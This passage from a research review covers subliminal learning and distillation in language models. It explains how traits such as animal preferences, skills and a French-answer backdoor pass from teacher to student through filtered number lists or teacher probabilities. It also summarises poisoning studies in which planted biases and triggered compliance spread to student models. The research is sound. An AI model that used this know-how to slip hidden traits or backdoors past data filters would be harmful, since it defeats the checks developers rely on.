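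Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found the same pattern within individual models. Before fine-tuning Qwen, Gemma and Olmo models, they measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the model's activations. Questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, which cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. They did not test whether distance explains why some model families are more susceptible than others, but it could, since each model arranges the same questions differently in its activations.

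### What a student copies from another provider's model

Ordinary distillation uses the same mechanism without an attacker, so a student can pick up any habit visible in its teacher's text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at OpenAI, notes that major AI providers have repeatedly reported industrial-scale distillation of their models. Distillation between companies' models also happens openly, as when DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers.

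The most conspicuous habit is a model calling itself by another model's name. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, used prompts designed to make models misstate their identity. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model, such as Claude or GPT, in 25% of tests. The figure fell to 7% when they counted only prompts that did not contain such names, so the prompts may have caused many of the wrong answers. *STEMMA* (2026) reports failure rates from 0% to 82% across models under a different set of adversarial prompts.

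A model giving the wrong name for itself is weak evidence of distillation. Lee and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B claimed another identity in 21% of tests and the chat version in 0.1%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 29% and 8%. Base models have not yet been trained to use a particular name, and the web text they learn from contains many published chatbot conversations. Later training can also stop a model from claiming another identity, so a model that names itself correctly may still have learned from another company's outputs.

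Imitation of style is harder to measure because chat models resemble one another anyway. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate how closely models' answers resembled those of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. The high scores for Qwen-Max and DeepSeek are consistent with imitation, but similar training data or similar standards for a good answer could also explain them.

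Rawat and colleagues had firmer evidence because they trained the students themselves. They fine-tuned small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on answers from Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, and kept the 19 students that improved. At least 13 of these had a teacher from another family. To identify the teacher, they compared the student with an earlier version of the same model:

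score = average loss of the earlier version − average loss of the student,

where both losses are per token, on text from a candidate teacher. If the text has a loss of 1.2 under the earlier version and 0.9 under the student, the score is 0.3. The candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher.

With four candidate teachers, this method picked the right one for every student. The student's loss alone never did so when the teacher was Qwen3 or GPT-OSS. Training had made the student more like its teacher, but its loss was still lower on another model's text.

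Some of the habits students copy are recognizable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, and Rawat and colleagues found that students trained on their outputs keep this habit. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that abstract templates in a student's writing also point to its teacher, but that comparing the wording of their outputs is not a reliable test.

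Student models can also copy a teacher's errors. Sun and colleagues describe work by Chaudhari and colleagues in which biases planted in a teacher with as few as 25 poisoned examples passed to students and grew stronger. Sun and colleagues found similar copying across families when models from five other developers learned from poisoned poems to insert the words that GPT-4o had inserted.

There is less direct evidence on refusals. Souly and colleagues used harmful answers from jailbroken models to teach Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to comply after a trigger, which shows that compliance can spread through text. Refusals can spread in the same way. In Meade and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, the chat model's answers passed on the refusals visible in the training text, but little of the model's resistance to suffixes, which the text did not show. That experiment stayed within one family, so we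 still have no measurement of how closely a student from another family would copy a teacher's pattern of refusals.

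## How number sequences carry a trait between copies of one model

In subliminal learning, a student model copies what its training text shows, as in ordinary distillation, but also acquires a trait that the text does not visibly contain. The effect is strongest when the student and teacher start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025, and most later experiments follow their procedure.

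### The procedure

1. The experimenter adds a line to the teacher's system prompt telling it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher receives thousands of requests to continue a short list of numbers. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the request lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values. The teacher's answer begins 654, 823, 571.
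3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on the remaining requests and answers, often about 10,000 of them, without the line about owls.
5. The experimenter asks this student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings, and compares its share of owl answers with the original model's.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, reports a typical result. Six Qwen2.5 students trained on numbers from a copy with a preference for cats named the cat in 67.7% of their answers on average, up from 2.0%. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 86%, so the outcome varies a lot between runs. The filter was stricter than usual because a second model removed lists that might allude to cats, for example through the number 9 (for nine lives) or character codes that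 spell "cat".

Some traits transfer much more easily than others. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that Cloud and colleagues found that traits transferred reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5 only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. One-word questions can also fail to detect a trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students name "Qwen" as their favorite animal, yet mention the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

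### The shared-initialization argument

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why training on numbers can change a model's preference about animals. The argument depends on the model that generated the numbers and the model trained on them having the same starting weights.

Suppose one small training step toward liking owls changes the teacher's weights by Δ. On any input, including a list of numbers, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student starts from the same weights, so it has the same J. It takes a small step that reduces the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step is

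s = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is a positive number that depends on the learning rate. The dot product of the two models' steps is

Δ · s = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. It is positive whenever the teacher's output on that input changed at all. Since Δ is the direction in which owl preference rises fastest, a student step with a positive dot product also raises owl preference.

For example, suppose a model has two weights. Owl training moves the teacher's weights by (3, 1), and the number output responds to the weights with strengths (1, 2), so the output rises by 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. To match the teacher's output, the student moves its weights in proportion to 5 × (1, 2), or (5, 10). The student's owl preference responds to the weights with strengths (3, 1), so the preference rises in proportion to 3 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 25. In a student with different starting weights, the preference can rise or fall.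 If it responds with strengths (3, −2), the same step changes it in proportion to 3 × 5 − 2 × 10 = −5, lowering it.

The argument assumes that both models take a single small step of plain gradient descent on all their weights, and that the student is trained on the teacher's full output probabilities. Sampled text is a noisy substitute for those probabilities, but averaged over many samples, it moves the weights in the same direction.

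The standard owl experiment breaks another assumption because the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, which does not change its weights, so Δ is zero. Strictly, the argument covers only teachers that acquired the trait through training. Such teachers also pass on the trait, though less well in the one comparison Blank and colleagues ran. A student of a teacher fine-tuned to prefer cats named the cat 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data.

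*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to teachers that train for many steps. It shows that a component with the right sign persists, but other terms appear as the weights drift and the teacher learns from other examples, so the simple guarantee no longer holds.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They used a small image classifier from the original study, with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits using the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, students classified an average of 55% of real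 digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although they had never trained on a digit.

On 78% of steps, the training update that matched the extra outputs also favored digit recognition, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this favorable component, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. However, they kept the component on steps where it hurt digit recognition, which would lower accuracy by itself. Removing it in both cases would have been a fairer test.

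Even where the argument holds, it establishes only the direction of the effect. The size depends on how much of the teacher's change shows up in the outputs the student sees. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) mainly covers quantum networks but also includes tests on ordinary ones. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognize both digits and clothing, then taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. A student from the same starting point learned only from the teacher's digit scores on pictures of digits. A very small network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, while two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, picked up almost none. In the experiment with extra outputs, transfer also weakened when the teacher had moved far from the shared starting point, as expected, since the argument is about small steps.

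Tang and colleagues found some transfer between small models with different starting weights, so shared starting weights are not strictly necessary. But they would explain why traits transfer so much more strongly between copies of one model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that arbitrary structure in the weights, much like that in a random network, links an animal to certain numbers, so a student needs the same structure to make the same link. As evidence, it reports that adding random noise to the teacher's and student's weights increased transfer by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama. If the link depended on what the models had learned about animals and numbers, noise should have weakened it.

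### Entangled tokens

The shared-initialization argument does not cover which parts of the number lists matter. In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that certain numbers carry the signal because their probabilities are tied to that of the animal's name, a link they call token entanglement. As Feng and colleagues summarize it, raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, which then appear more often in the teacher's lists. A student that learns to output those tokens more often also becomes more likely to output "owl".

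The tokens "owl" and "413" can be linked because a model computes each logit as the dot product of its final activations with a fixed vector for that token. Suppose the vectors for "owl" and "413" have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.2. A change in the activations along the "owl" vector that adds 5 to the logit of "owl" also adds 1 to the logit of "413", making "413" about 2.7 times as likely relative to a number whose logit did not change. The reverse also holds, so training on "413" can raise the logit of "owl".

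Several results suggest that entanglement is not the whole explanation. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that the effect survived when they trained students without the entangled numbers. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement does not explain why a student that learned to like cats never names the cat as its least favorite animal. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely, the student should sometimes give that answer too.

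Tang and colleagues report that shuffling the numbers across answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. If individual numbers carried the trait, shuffling would have left the signal intact, so the order of the numbers or their connection to the request must matter in those models.

Their own experiments gave a different result for smaller models. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw based on those counts. The new lists had no meaningful order and no connection to the requests, but training on them still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models with 160 million parameters. In four OLMo models with about a billion parameters, it produced only 5 to 36%. How much of the signal comes from number frequencies therefore seems to depend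 on the model.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues looked instead for positions in a list where the teacher's preference affects what it writes. Suppose a teacher that loves cats writes 412 at some point. They ask what teachers that love owls or dogs would have written, given the same request and the same numbers so far. If at least one of them would have written something else, 412 is a divergence token; otherwise, it gives no information about which animal the teacher loves.

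Divergence tokens made up about 5 to 18% of the data. The preference still transferred when students trained only on those tokens, but little or none of it did when they trained only on the rest. Some early layers matter most, and fine-tuning just one of them was enough to transfer the preference.

The effect also did not depend on random sampling. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that a trait can transfer without the student reconstructing the teacher's probabilities from thousands of random samples, which was one earlier explanation. Nief and colleagues found that a cat preference transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token.

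Two later studies support the idea that a few tokens carry most of the signal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures how much a prompt about the trait changes the log-probability of each token, compared with a neutral prompt. In lists from an owl-loving Qwen teacher, the five tokens with the largest changes accounted for an average of 67% of the total change in a list. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) estimates how strongly each training token influences the student. For most animals, the most influential tokens were mostly divergence tokens, and training on the most influential 10% of the other tokens did not reproduce the effect. But divergence tokens worked less well on OLMo.

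Small changes to the data usually suppress the transfer. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the requests mostly stopped it, even when the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases. This could be because a number that points to a cat-loving teacher after one wording of a request may be an ordinary choice after another.

Mixing number lists from Qwen and Gemma teachers that share a preference also mostly stopped the transfer. This fits the idea that each model encodes the preference in different tokens. But mixing also reduces the share of data from the student's own base model, which may be part of the reason.

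### Steering vector distillation

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not what the student learns from it. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. They compare two average changes in activations, both measured on requests for numbers:

teacher vector = average of h(trait prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)

student vector = average of h′(neutral prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)

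Here x is a request, h gives the original model's activations at one layer, and h′ gives the student's. The teacher vector is the change in activations caused by the system prompt, and the student vector is the change caused by training. As students trained on a biased teacher's numbers, the two vectors became more similar in direction. For students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers, the cosine similarity with the teacher vector stayed near 0.1.

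Blank and colleagues then tested whether each vector was sufficient and necessary. They removed the teacher's system prompt and added the teacher vector to the model's activations while it wrote numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired the trait. When the researchers instead kept the system prompt and removed the vector, the students acquired almost none of the trait.

Adding the student vector to the original model made it express the trait without any training. Resetting a trained student's activations along that vector to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait. With the fine-tuned teacher described earlier, adding the student vector reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%.

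Numbers can carry such a vector because it affects everything the model writes, not just text about animals. Adding the cat vector to the original Qwen model reduced its loss on a cat-loving teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token. The full system prompt would have reduced the loss by 0.141, so the vector accounts for about a third of the prompt's effect on the numbers. Training a student to lower its loss on those numbers therefore pushes it toward the vector. Once learned, the vector also affects the student's answers about animals.

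The process works even when the vector has no meaning. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, students still learned to act as if they were steered the same way, but they showed no recognizable trait.

### How far the steering account goes

If a student learns a vector, only traits that a vector can produce should transfer. Blank and colleagues tested this with preferences for 16 animals. In Qwen, how well a vector produced a preference correlated at 0.75 with how well students learned it. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs failed to produce a preference, and no student learned those preferences.

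But Feng and colleagues later achieved strong transfer of preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same Qwen model, using a very small adapter and a carefully chosen learning rate. They used a different measure, counting mentions of the animal in everyday answers, while Blank and colleagues asked for a favorite animal. Even so, some of the original failures probably came from the training settings or the test rather than a limit on what can transfer.

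Tang and colleagues also compared 102 Pythia teachers that they had fine-tuned to prefer dogs. The strength of a teacher's preference explained 74% of the variation in how the students ranked, and the effectiveness of its steering vector explained only another 0.3 percentage points. Teachers with strong preferences also tend to have effective vectors, so this result does not show that students learn something other than a vector.

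The results of Nief and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a single vector that acts everywhere. They trained students on numbers from a Qwen teacher that loved wolves, using a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. One student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. In students trained under the default prompt, they switched the learned changes on and off at individual tokens. Leaving the changes on only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching them off only there removed nearly all of it. The student seems to learn a change that depends on familiar words in its prompt. That change may still add much the same vector once those words trigger it.

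More complex traits may need more than one vector. *Beyond Owls* transferred two skills, letter counting and predicting the outputs of a small random network. On unfamiliar test questions, the students did better than models given a steering vector for the skill. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that students of steered teachers imitate a steering vector, while students of prompted teachers do not. This finding directly contradicts Blank and colleagues' account of the standard experiment, and the conflict is unresolved. The steering account also does not cover the digit classifier. When Blank and colleagues allowed a digit-classifier student to learn only constant additions to its activations, its accuracy stayed close to chance.

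### Why Qwen's numbers do not teach OLMo

The steering account could explain why the effect is weak between different base models. A vector for liking cats should have similar effects on text about animals in any model, but its side effects on lists of numbers may be specific to one model. Filtering removes the text about animals, so only the side effects remain in the data.

Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3, using vectors for four animals and six emotions. They steered each model with its own vectors and measured how well it then predicted text written by itself or by the other model under a matching prompt. The score was

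(loss without steering − loss with steering) / loss without steering.

A positive score means the vector helps predict the text. In the Qwen example above, the loss fell from 0.727 to 0.682, a score of about 6%.

Vectors most reliably improved predictions of text from the model they came from. OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers worse. So if an OLMo student trained on a cat-loving Qwen teacher's numbers, moving along its own cat vector would raise its loss, and training would tend to push it away from the preference. This is consistent with another result in the same paper, that preferences did not transfer when the teacher was one of these models and the student was the other. But between two versions of OLMo 3, each version's vectors helped predict the other's numbers, though less than its own.

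Despite this result, Qwen and OLMo could represent cats in similar ways but associate different numbers with them. Armstrong and colleagues moved refusal directions between families with a linear map, so models can share directions for a concept once their coordinates are aligned. The test also covers only one pair of families, and it measures predictions rather than the effects of training.

### Are low-rank adapters necessary?

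Researchers have disagreed about whether subliminal learning is a general property of training or a side effect of particular methods. The four studies below tested full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and plain gradient descent, which uses the same learning rate for every weight.

| Study | Full fine-tuning | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | No transfer of preferences | No transfer |
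| Nief and colleagues | No transfer | Transfer with adapters |
| Feng and colleagues | Transfer with enough data | Transfer with adapters and enough data |
| Tang and colleagues | Transfer only with plain gradient descent | Transfer with or without adapters |

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of low-rank adapters because transfer rose and then fell as they increased the adapter's rank. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and owl preferences at rank 64, and full fine-tuning transferred neither.

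Feng and colleagues traced this pattern to the learning rate. Under the usual scaling, adapters of lower rank need a higher learning rate, so using one rate for all ranks disadvantages the lowest. After they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred best. With 25,800 number lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

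More data largely closed that gap. With 500,000 lists, students at every tested rank acquired a strong preference for cats, as did fully fine-tuned students. A fully fine-tuned student needed a million lists to acquire a preference for dogs. Repeating a small dataset worked less well than adding new lists. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, high-rank students still had weaker preferences than students that had seen 25,800 different lists twice.

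Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference is a simple change to the model, and that anything favoring simple changes helps the preference transfer. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorize the lists instead of learning the preference. They tested this by penalizing large weights in an adapter of rank 128. With 10,000 lists, the student named the cat 0% of the time without the penalty and 78% with it. If they are right, complex traits should need a higher rank. In one test, a backdoor that made the student answer in French transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 rather than rank 1.

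Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so these results show what is possible rather than what usually happens. When they instead chose the rates at which students best predicted new number lists, cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low ranks, but owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank. A developer who tunes training in the usual way might therefore see no effect for some traits.

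### Are adaptive optimizers necessary?

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, also divides each change by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. If two weights have steady gradients of 100 and 0.1, plain gradient descent changes the first a thousand times as much as the second, while Adam changes them about equally. Blank and colleagues found that a small share of adapter weights had very large gradients. They concluded that under plain gradient descent these weights drown out the weak signal along the teacher vector, so transferring the trait requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam.

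This result was puzzling because the shared-initialization argument assumes plain gradient descent on all weights. Adam can break that guarantee. Suppose owl training moves a teacher's two weights by (1, 3), and the number output responds to them with strengths (4, −1). A plain step for the student is proportional to (4, −1), which changes its owl preference by 1 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 1. Adam's first step makes the two weight changes equal in size, giving (1, −1), so the preference changes by 1 − 3 = −2.

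Later experiments showed that plain gradient descent can also transfer a trait if the learning rate is high enough. Feng and colleagues used a rate of 3, versus 0.0002 for Adam. With the same number of training steps, plain gradient descent transferred a cat preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 repeated lists, while Adam succeeded even with the repeated lists. Adam therefore makes transfer easier in this setting but is not necessary. Blank and colleagues say they could not reproduce the transfer using Nief and colleagues' settings for plain gradient descent.

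Tang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-160M, without an adapter, on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that preferred dogs or lions. Plain gradient descent transferred both preferences, though less strongly than with an adapter. Adam, an adaptive optimizer, transferred neither at any of eight learning rates. So transfer requires neither an adapter nor an adaptive optimizer, at least in this small model.

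The training that transferred the preference also reduced the model's general ability. At the learning rates that worked best, the loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 per token, more than in the control students. One of the five students in the main dog experiment became no better at predicting ordinary text than a model that uses only the frequency of each token. Damage alone does not produce the preference, since training with Adam at one learning rate caused at least as much damage without any transfer.

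## How much number data and teacher probabilities carry between base models

Most experiments on subliminal learning use the same base model for teacher and student. When Cloud and colleagues used different ones, such as GPT-4.1 as the teacher and a Qwen model as the student, the preference for owls did not transfer. This seemed to be because transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Tang and colleagues have since trained about 72,000 students on number lists and found some transfer even between models with different starting weights and architectures, though it is usually very weak. When students learn from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead, transfer between different models can be as strong as when teacher and student share a base model.

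### Number lists between small models

Tang and colleagues worked with base models, which continue text rather than answer questions. They fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the dog", had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and trained students on 10,000 of its continuations. They then gave each student 50 new openings, such as "My ideal animal is the", and measured the probability of "dog" as the next word, so the gains below are percentage points of probability, not shares of answers. Control students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference.

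For most pairs of models, Tang and colleagues combined ten teachers with 30 to 56 training settings for the student. When the teacher and student had different base models, most combinations had little or no effect, so an average could hide transfer that occurs in only some of them. They therefore counted exceedances, which are students that give the animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of models, whatever settings those controls used.

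Some students will beat every control by chance, because each training setting has one control and usually ten students. The researchers used a permutation test to estimate how many. If the teacher's preference made no difference, any model in a setting could equally well have been the control. The test picked one model at random in each setting to count as the control, then recounted the students that beat every control. It repeated this 20,000 times. For Pythia models that differed in both initial weights and data order, 95% of the random counts were no higher than 586, and none reached the real count of 5,010 out of 26,879 students.

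The table gives the share of students that beat every control and their median gain over their matched controls. The Pythia rows at the top combine results for dogs, cats, lions and pigs, and the last column gives the median for dogs alone. The OLMo rows at the bottom are for elephants.

| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median gain among these | Dogs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 49.0 |
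| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | |

In every row, far more students beat every control than would be expected by chance, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. The medians cover only those students, leaving out 3% in the first row and 81% in the fourth, so they are not typical gains. Across all students, the average gain was 34 points higher within the same Pythia model than between Pythia models that differed in both respects.

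For dogs, the median is 5.6 between two Pythia models and 2.5 between Pythia and OLMo. The lower Pythia median of 0.8 covers four animals, of which dogs have the highest median in every Pythia condition. Comparing 0.8 with 2.5 therefore doesn't show that preferences transfer better between Pythia and OLMo than between two Pythia models.

In Pythia, students that shared the teacher's initial weights but not its data order gained about 7 points more for dogs than students that shared only the data order or neither. In OLMo, sharing initial weights made no detectable difference.

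Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with the original initial weights, data order and software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models that had seen their training text in different orders. Changing the number of processors probably caused tiny numerical differences that accumulated over training.

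### Number lists between chat models

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, described earlier, provides the most direct comparison for chat models. A Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. According to the paper, Schrodi and colleagues also found some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen.

The Llama student's small gain may not come entirely from the teacher's preference. The baseline was the untrained Llama model rather than a control student trained on an ordinary Qwen model's numbers, and Dong and colleagues found that such numbers can shift animal preferences by themselves.

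### What the number frequencies carry

In the number-frequency experiment from the previous section, random draws that matched a biased teacher's number frequencies kept at least 40% of the transfer in Pythia and less than that in OLMo. Transfer depends on which numbers are common, not just on how uneven the frequencies are. When Tang and colleagues reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six tests.

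However, the Pythia teachers in this experiment averaged only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per answer, so their lists had almost no order for the random draws to disrupt. Twelve other teachers averaged 1.5 to 5 numbers, and for them only 11% of the transfer remained with the random draws. This may help explain why shuffling numbers across answers sharply reduced transfer in chat models, which usually write longer lists. List length does not explain the difference between Pythia and OLMo, since the strongest OLMo teachers also wrote mostly single numbers.

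In all these tests, the teacher and student came from the same pretraining run, so the tests do not show whether number frequencies also carry the weaker signal between separately trained models.

### Teacher probabilities

In the soft-label experiments, the student wrote its own training text by continuing short excerpts from ordinary documents. The teacher computed its next-token probabilities at every position in that text, and training moved the student's probabilities toward them. At each position, the loss was

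Σᵥ S(v) log(S(v) / T(v)),

where S(v) and T(v) are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v. The sum covers the whole vocabulary the two models share. A filter removed continuations that mentioned animals, but the teacher's probability for "bear" still affected the loss at every position.

The teachers had learned to prefer bears by training on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how much people love bears. The control students' teachers had trained on similar documents that named no animals.

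Among versions of Pythia-160M with different initial weights or data orders, every student preferred the target animal more than its control did. Sharing a base model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues then tried 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family. In 26 of them, the average gain was at least 2 points, with a 95% interval above zero. In the other four, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had a billion or more parameters.

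Most of these pairs are closely related models. Twenty-four consist of Pythia models of different sizes, and two consist of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Only four cross model families, pairing Pythia with AMD-OLMo, and transfer succeeded in all four.

In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student gained more from a teacher built on a different base model than from one built on its own. The advantage was about 30 points when AMD-OLMo taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. In five of the 13, the teacher with the different base had the weaker preference for bears, so a stronger preference in the teacher cannot fully explain the larger gains.

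The probabilities of animal names explain much of the soft-label transfer. Tang and colleagues repeated the training using only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position, with and without 43 tokens that spell animal names. Removing the names sharply reduced transfer but did not eliminate it when both models were Pythia-160M. It left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

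For that second pair, the process looks much like ordinary imitation. The teacher gives "bear" a higher probability, and the student learns to do the same even though the word never appears in the training text. A filter that checks only the text cannot stop this. The researchers report this test for only one pair of different models, so it is unclear whether animal names matter as much between Pythia and AMD-OLMo.

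### Strong teachers and strong students

Swapping teacher and student can greatly change how much transfers, even between models of the same size and architecture. For example, Tang and colleagues compared three OLMo models trained on different text collections. The one trained on C4 had the weakest transfer to copies of itself, but its transfer to the other two was comparatively strong.

To study the two roles separately, the researchers used copies of Pythia-160M saved at 13 points during pretraining, and trained students from every copy on numbers from every copy. They found that the results roughly followed a product:

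transfer from copy t to copy s ≈ aₜ × bₛ,

where aₜ measures how well copy t teaches and bₛ how well copy s learns. Across 13 such grids, covering ten Pythia models and up to four animals, this formula explained 85 to 97% of the variation.

Suppose copy A has a = 3 and b = 1, and copy B has a = 1 and b = 4. Transfer is the teacher's a times the student's b, so it is 12 from A to B but only 1 from B to A. It is 4 from B to itself, so B learns more from A than from its own numbers. A similar difference in teaching ability could explain why some students in the soft-label experiments learned more from another model than from their own.

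The formula describes copies from a single pretraining run. For separately trained models, it would also need a factor for how well the two models match, at least for number lists. Tang and colleagues trained students on the same lists, some with the teacher's base and some with another base. The student with the teacher's base gained more throughout training in 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons and all 15 OLMo comparisons.

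In the soft-label experiments, Pythia models became able to pass on a preference between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of pretraining, but could acquire one only after a further stage, between steps 2,000 and 4,000. When transfer fails, the cause may therefore be a poor teacher, a poor student or a poor match between them, and a result in one direction is little evidence about the other.

### Why some studies find no transfer

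Weak transfer is easy to miss. If the probability that a student names the dog rises from 1% to 1.8%, the median gain in the table, the student gives about eight more such answers per 1,000. Researchers who compare 1,000 answers before and after training can't distinguish that increase from sampling error. Tang and colleagues could detect gains this small because they read the probabilities directly and trained thousands of students. Researchers who train one student with one group of settings will also often pick a combination that does not work.

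*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that transfer is weaker between different models than within a model family, which is compatible with these results. Such a weak effect can be hard to distinguish from the drift caused by training on any numbers.

Transfer can fail even when teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that when the teacher was given a preference through a system prompt, meaningful transfer occurred in only one of four models tested. A failed transfer between different base models is therefore informative only if the same data works on a copy of the teacher's base model.

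Training length also affects the comparison. In Pythia, average transfer within the same model peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the number lists and then declined, while average transfer between different models was still rising after 20, so stopping early would make transfer between models look weaker. In OLMo, both peaked within five passes, so longer training does not always help.

Long training on number lists also made the Pythia students worse at predicting ordinary text, so the largest gains between Pythia models may overstate what would happen in a usable model. But this damage does not explain the preference, because control students deteriorated by a similar amount without acquiring it. In the two cases where Tang and colleagues could check transfer between models, no animal other than the dog gained more than 0.1 points. The OLMo students, which had almost no damage, also acquired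 preferences from different models.

### Skills and the choice of label

A skill may be harder to transfer than a preference. In *Beyond Owls*, a Qwen teacher trained to count letters wrote 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions, and a Nemotron student was then trained on them. The student got 9.5% of letter-counting questions right, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for the original model. A Qwen student trained on the same kind of data got 44.1%, compared with 26.6% for its control.

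The Nemotron result rules out a large effect but not a small one. With 3,300 test questions, sampling error alone would allow a true gain of up to about 1.6 points, or about 9% of the Qwen student's 17.5-point gain. The gain of the Llama student that learned to name cats was also probably less than a tenth of the Qwen student's, so the two results are compatible.

Nemotron also started out worse at the task than Qwen. The correct answers were spread evenly across the whole numbers from 0 to 10, so always giving the same answer would score 9.1%. Before training, Nemotron scored barely above that, while Qwen scored 27.3%. Nemotron's success after direct training does not show that unrelated text could teach it a skill it lacks.

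Teacher probabilities might make such a skill easier to transfer. *Beyond Owls* also tested whether a Qwen student could learn to predict the outputs of a small random network, which the original model could not do. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs after it was trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text. When it was trained on the sampled text alone, its predictions explained none of the variation, although it did learn to answer in the right format.

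A similar difference appeared with a backdoor that made Qwen answer in French when a question contained a female name. Students trained on a teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number lists answered these questions in French 23.5% of the time. A student trained on sampled numbers gave no French answers to them until it had trained on about 3.4 million lists, and its highest rate was 17.0%. The two tests used different kinds of teacher, so the choice between probabilities and sampled numbers may not explain the whole difference.

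The Nemotron student trained only on sampled text. Repeating the test with the teacher's probabilities would show whether training on sampled text caused the failure, but only if the two models' vocabularies overlap enough to compare those probabilities.

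## Hidden signals selected from ordinary preference data

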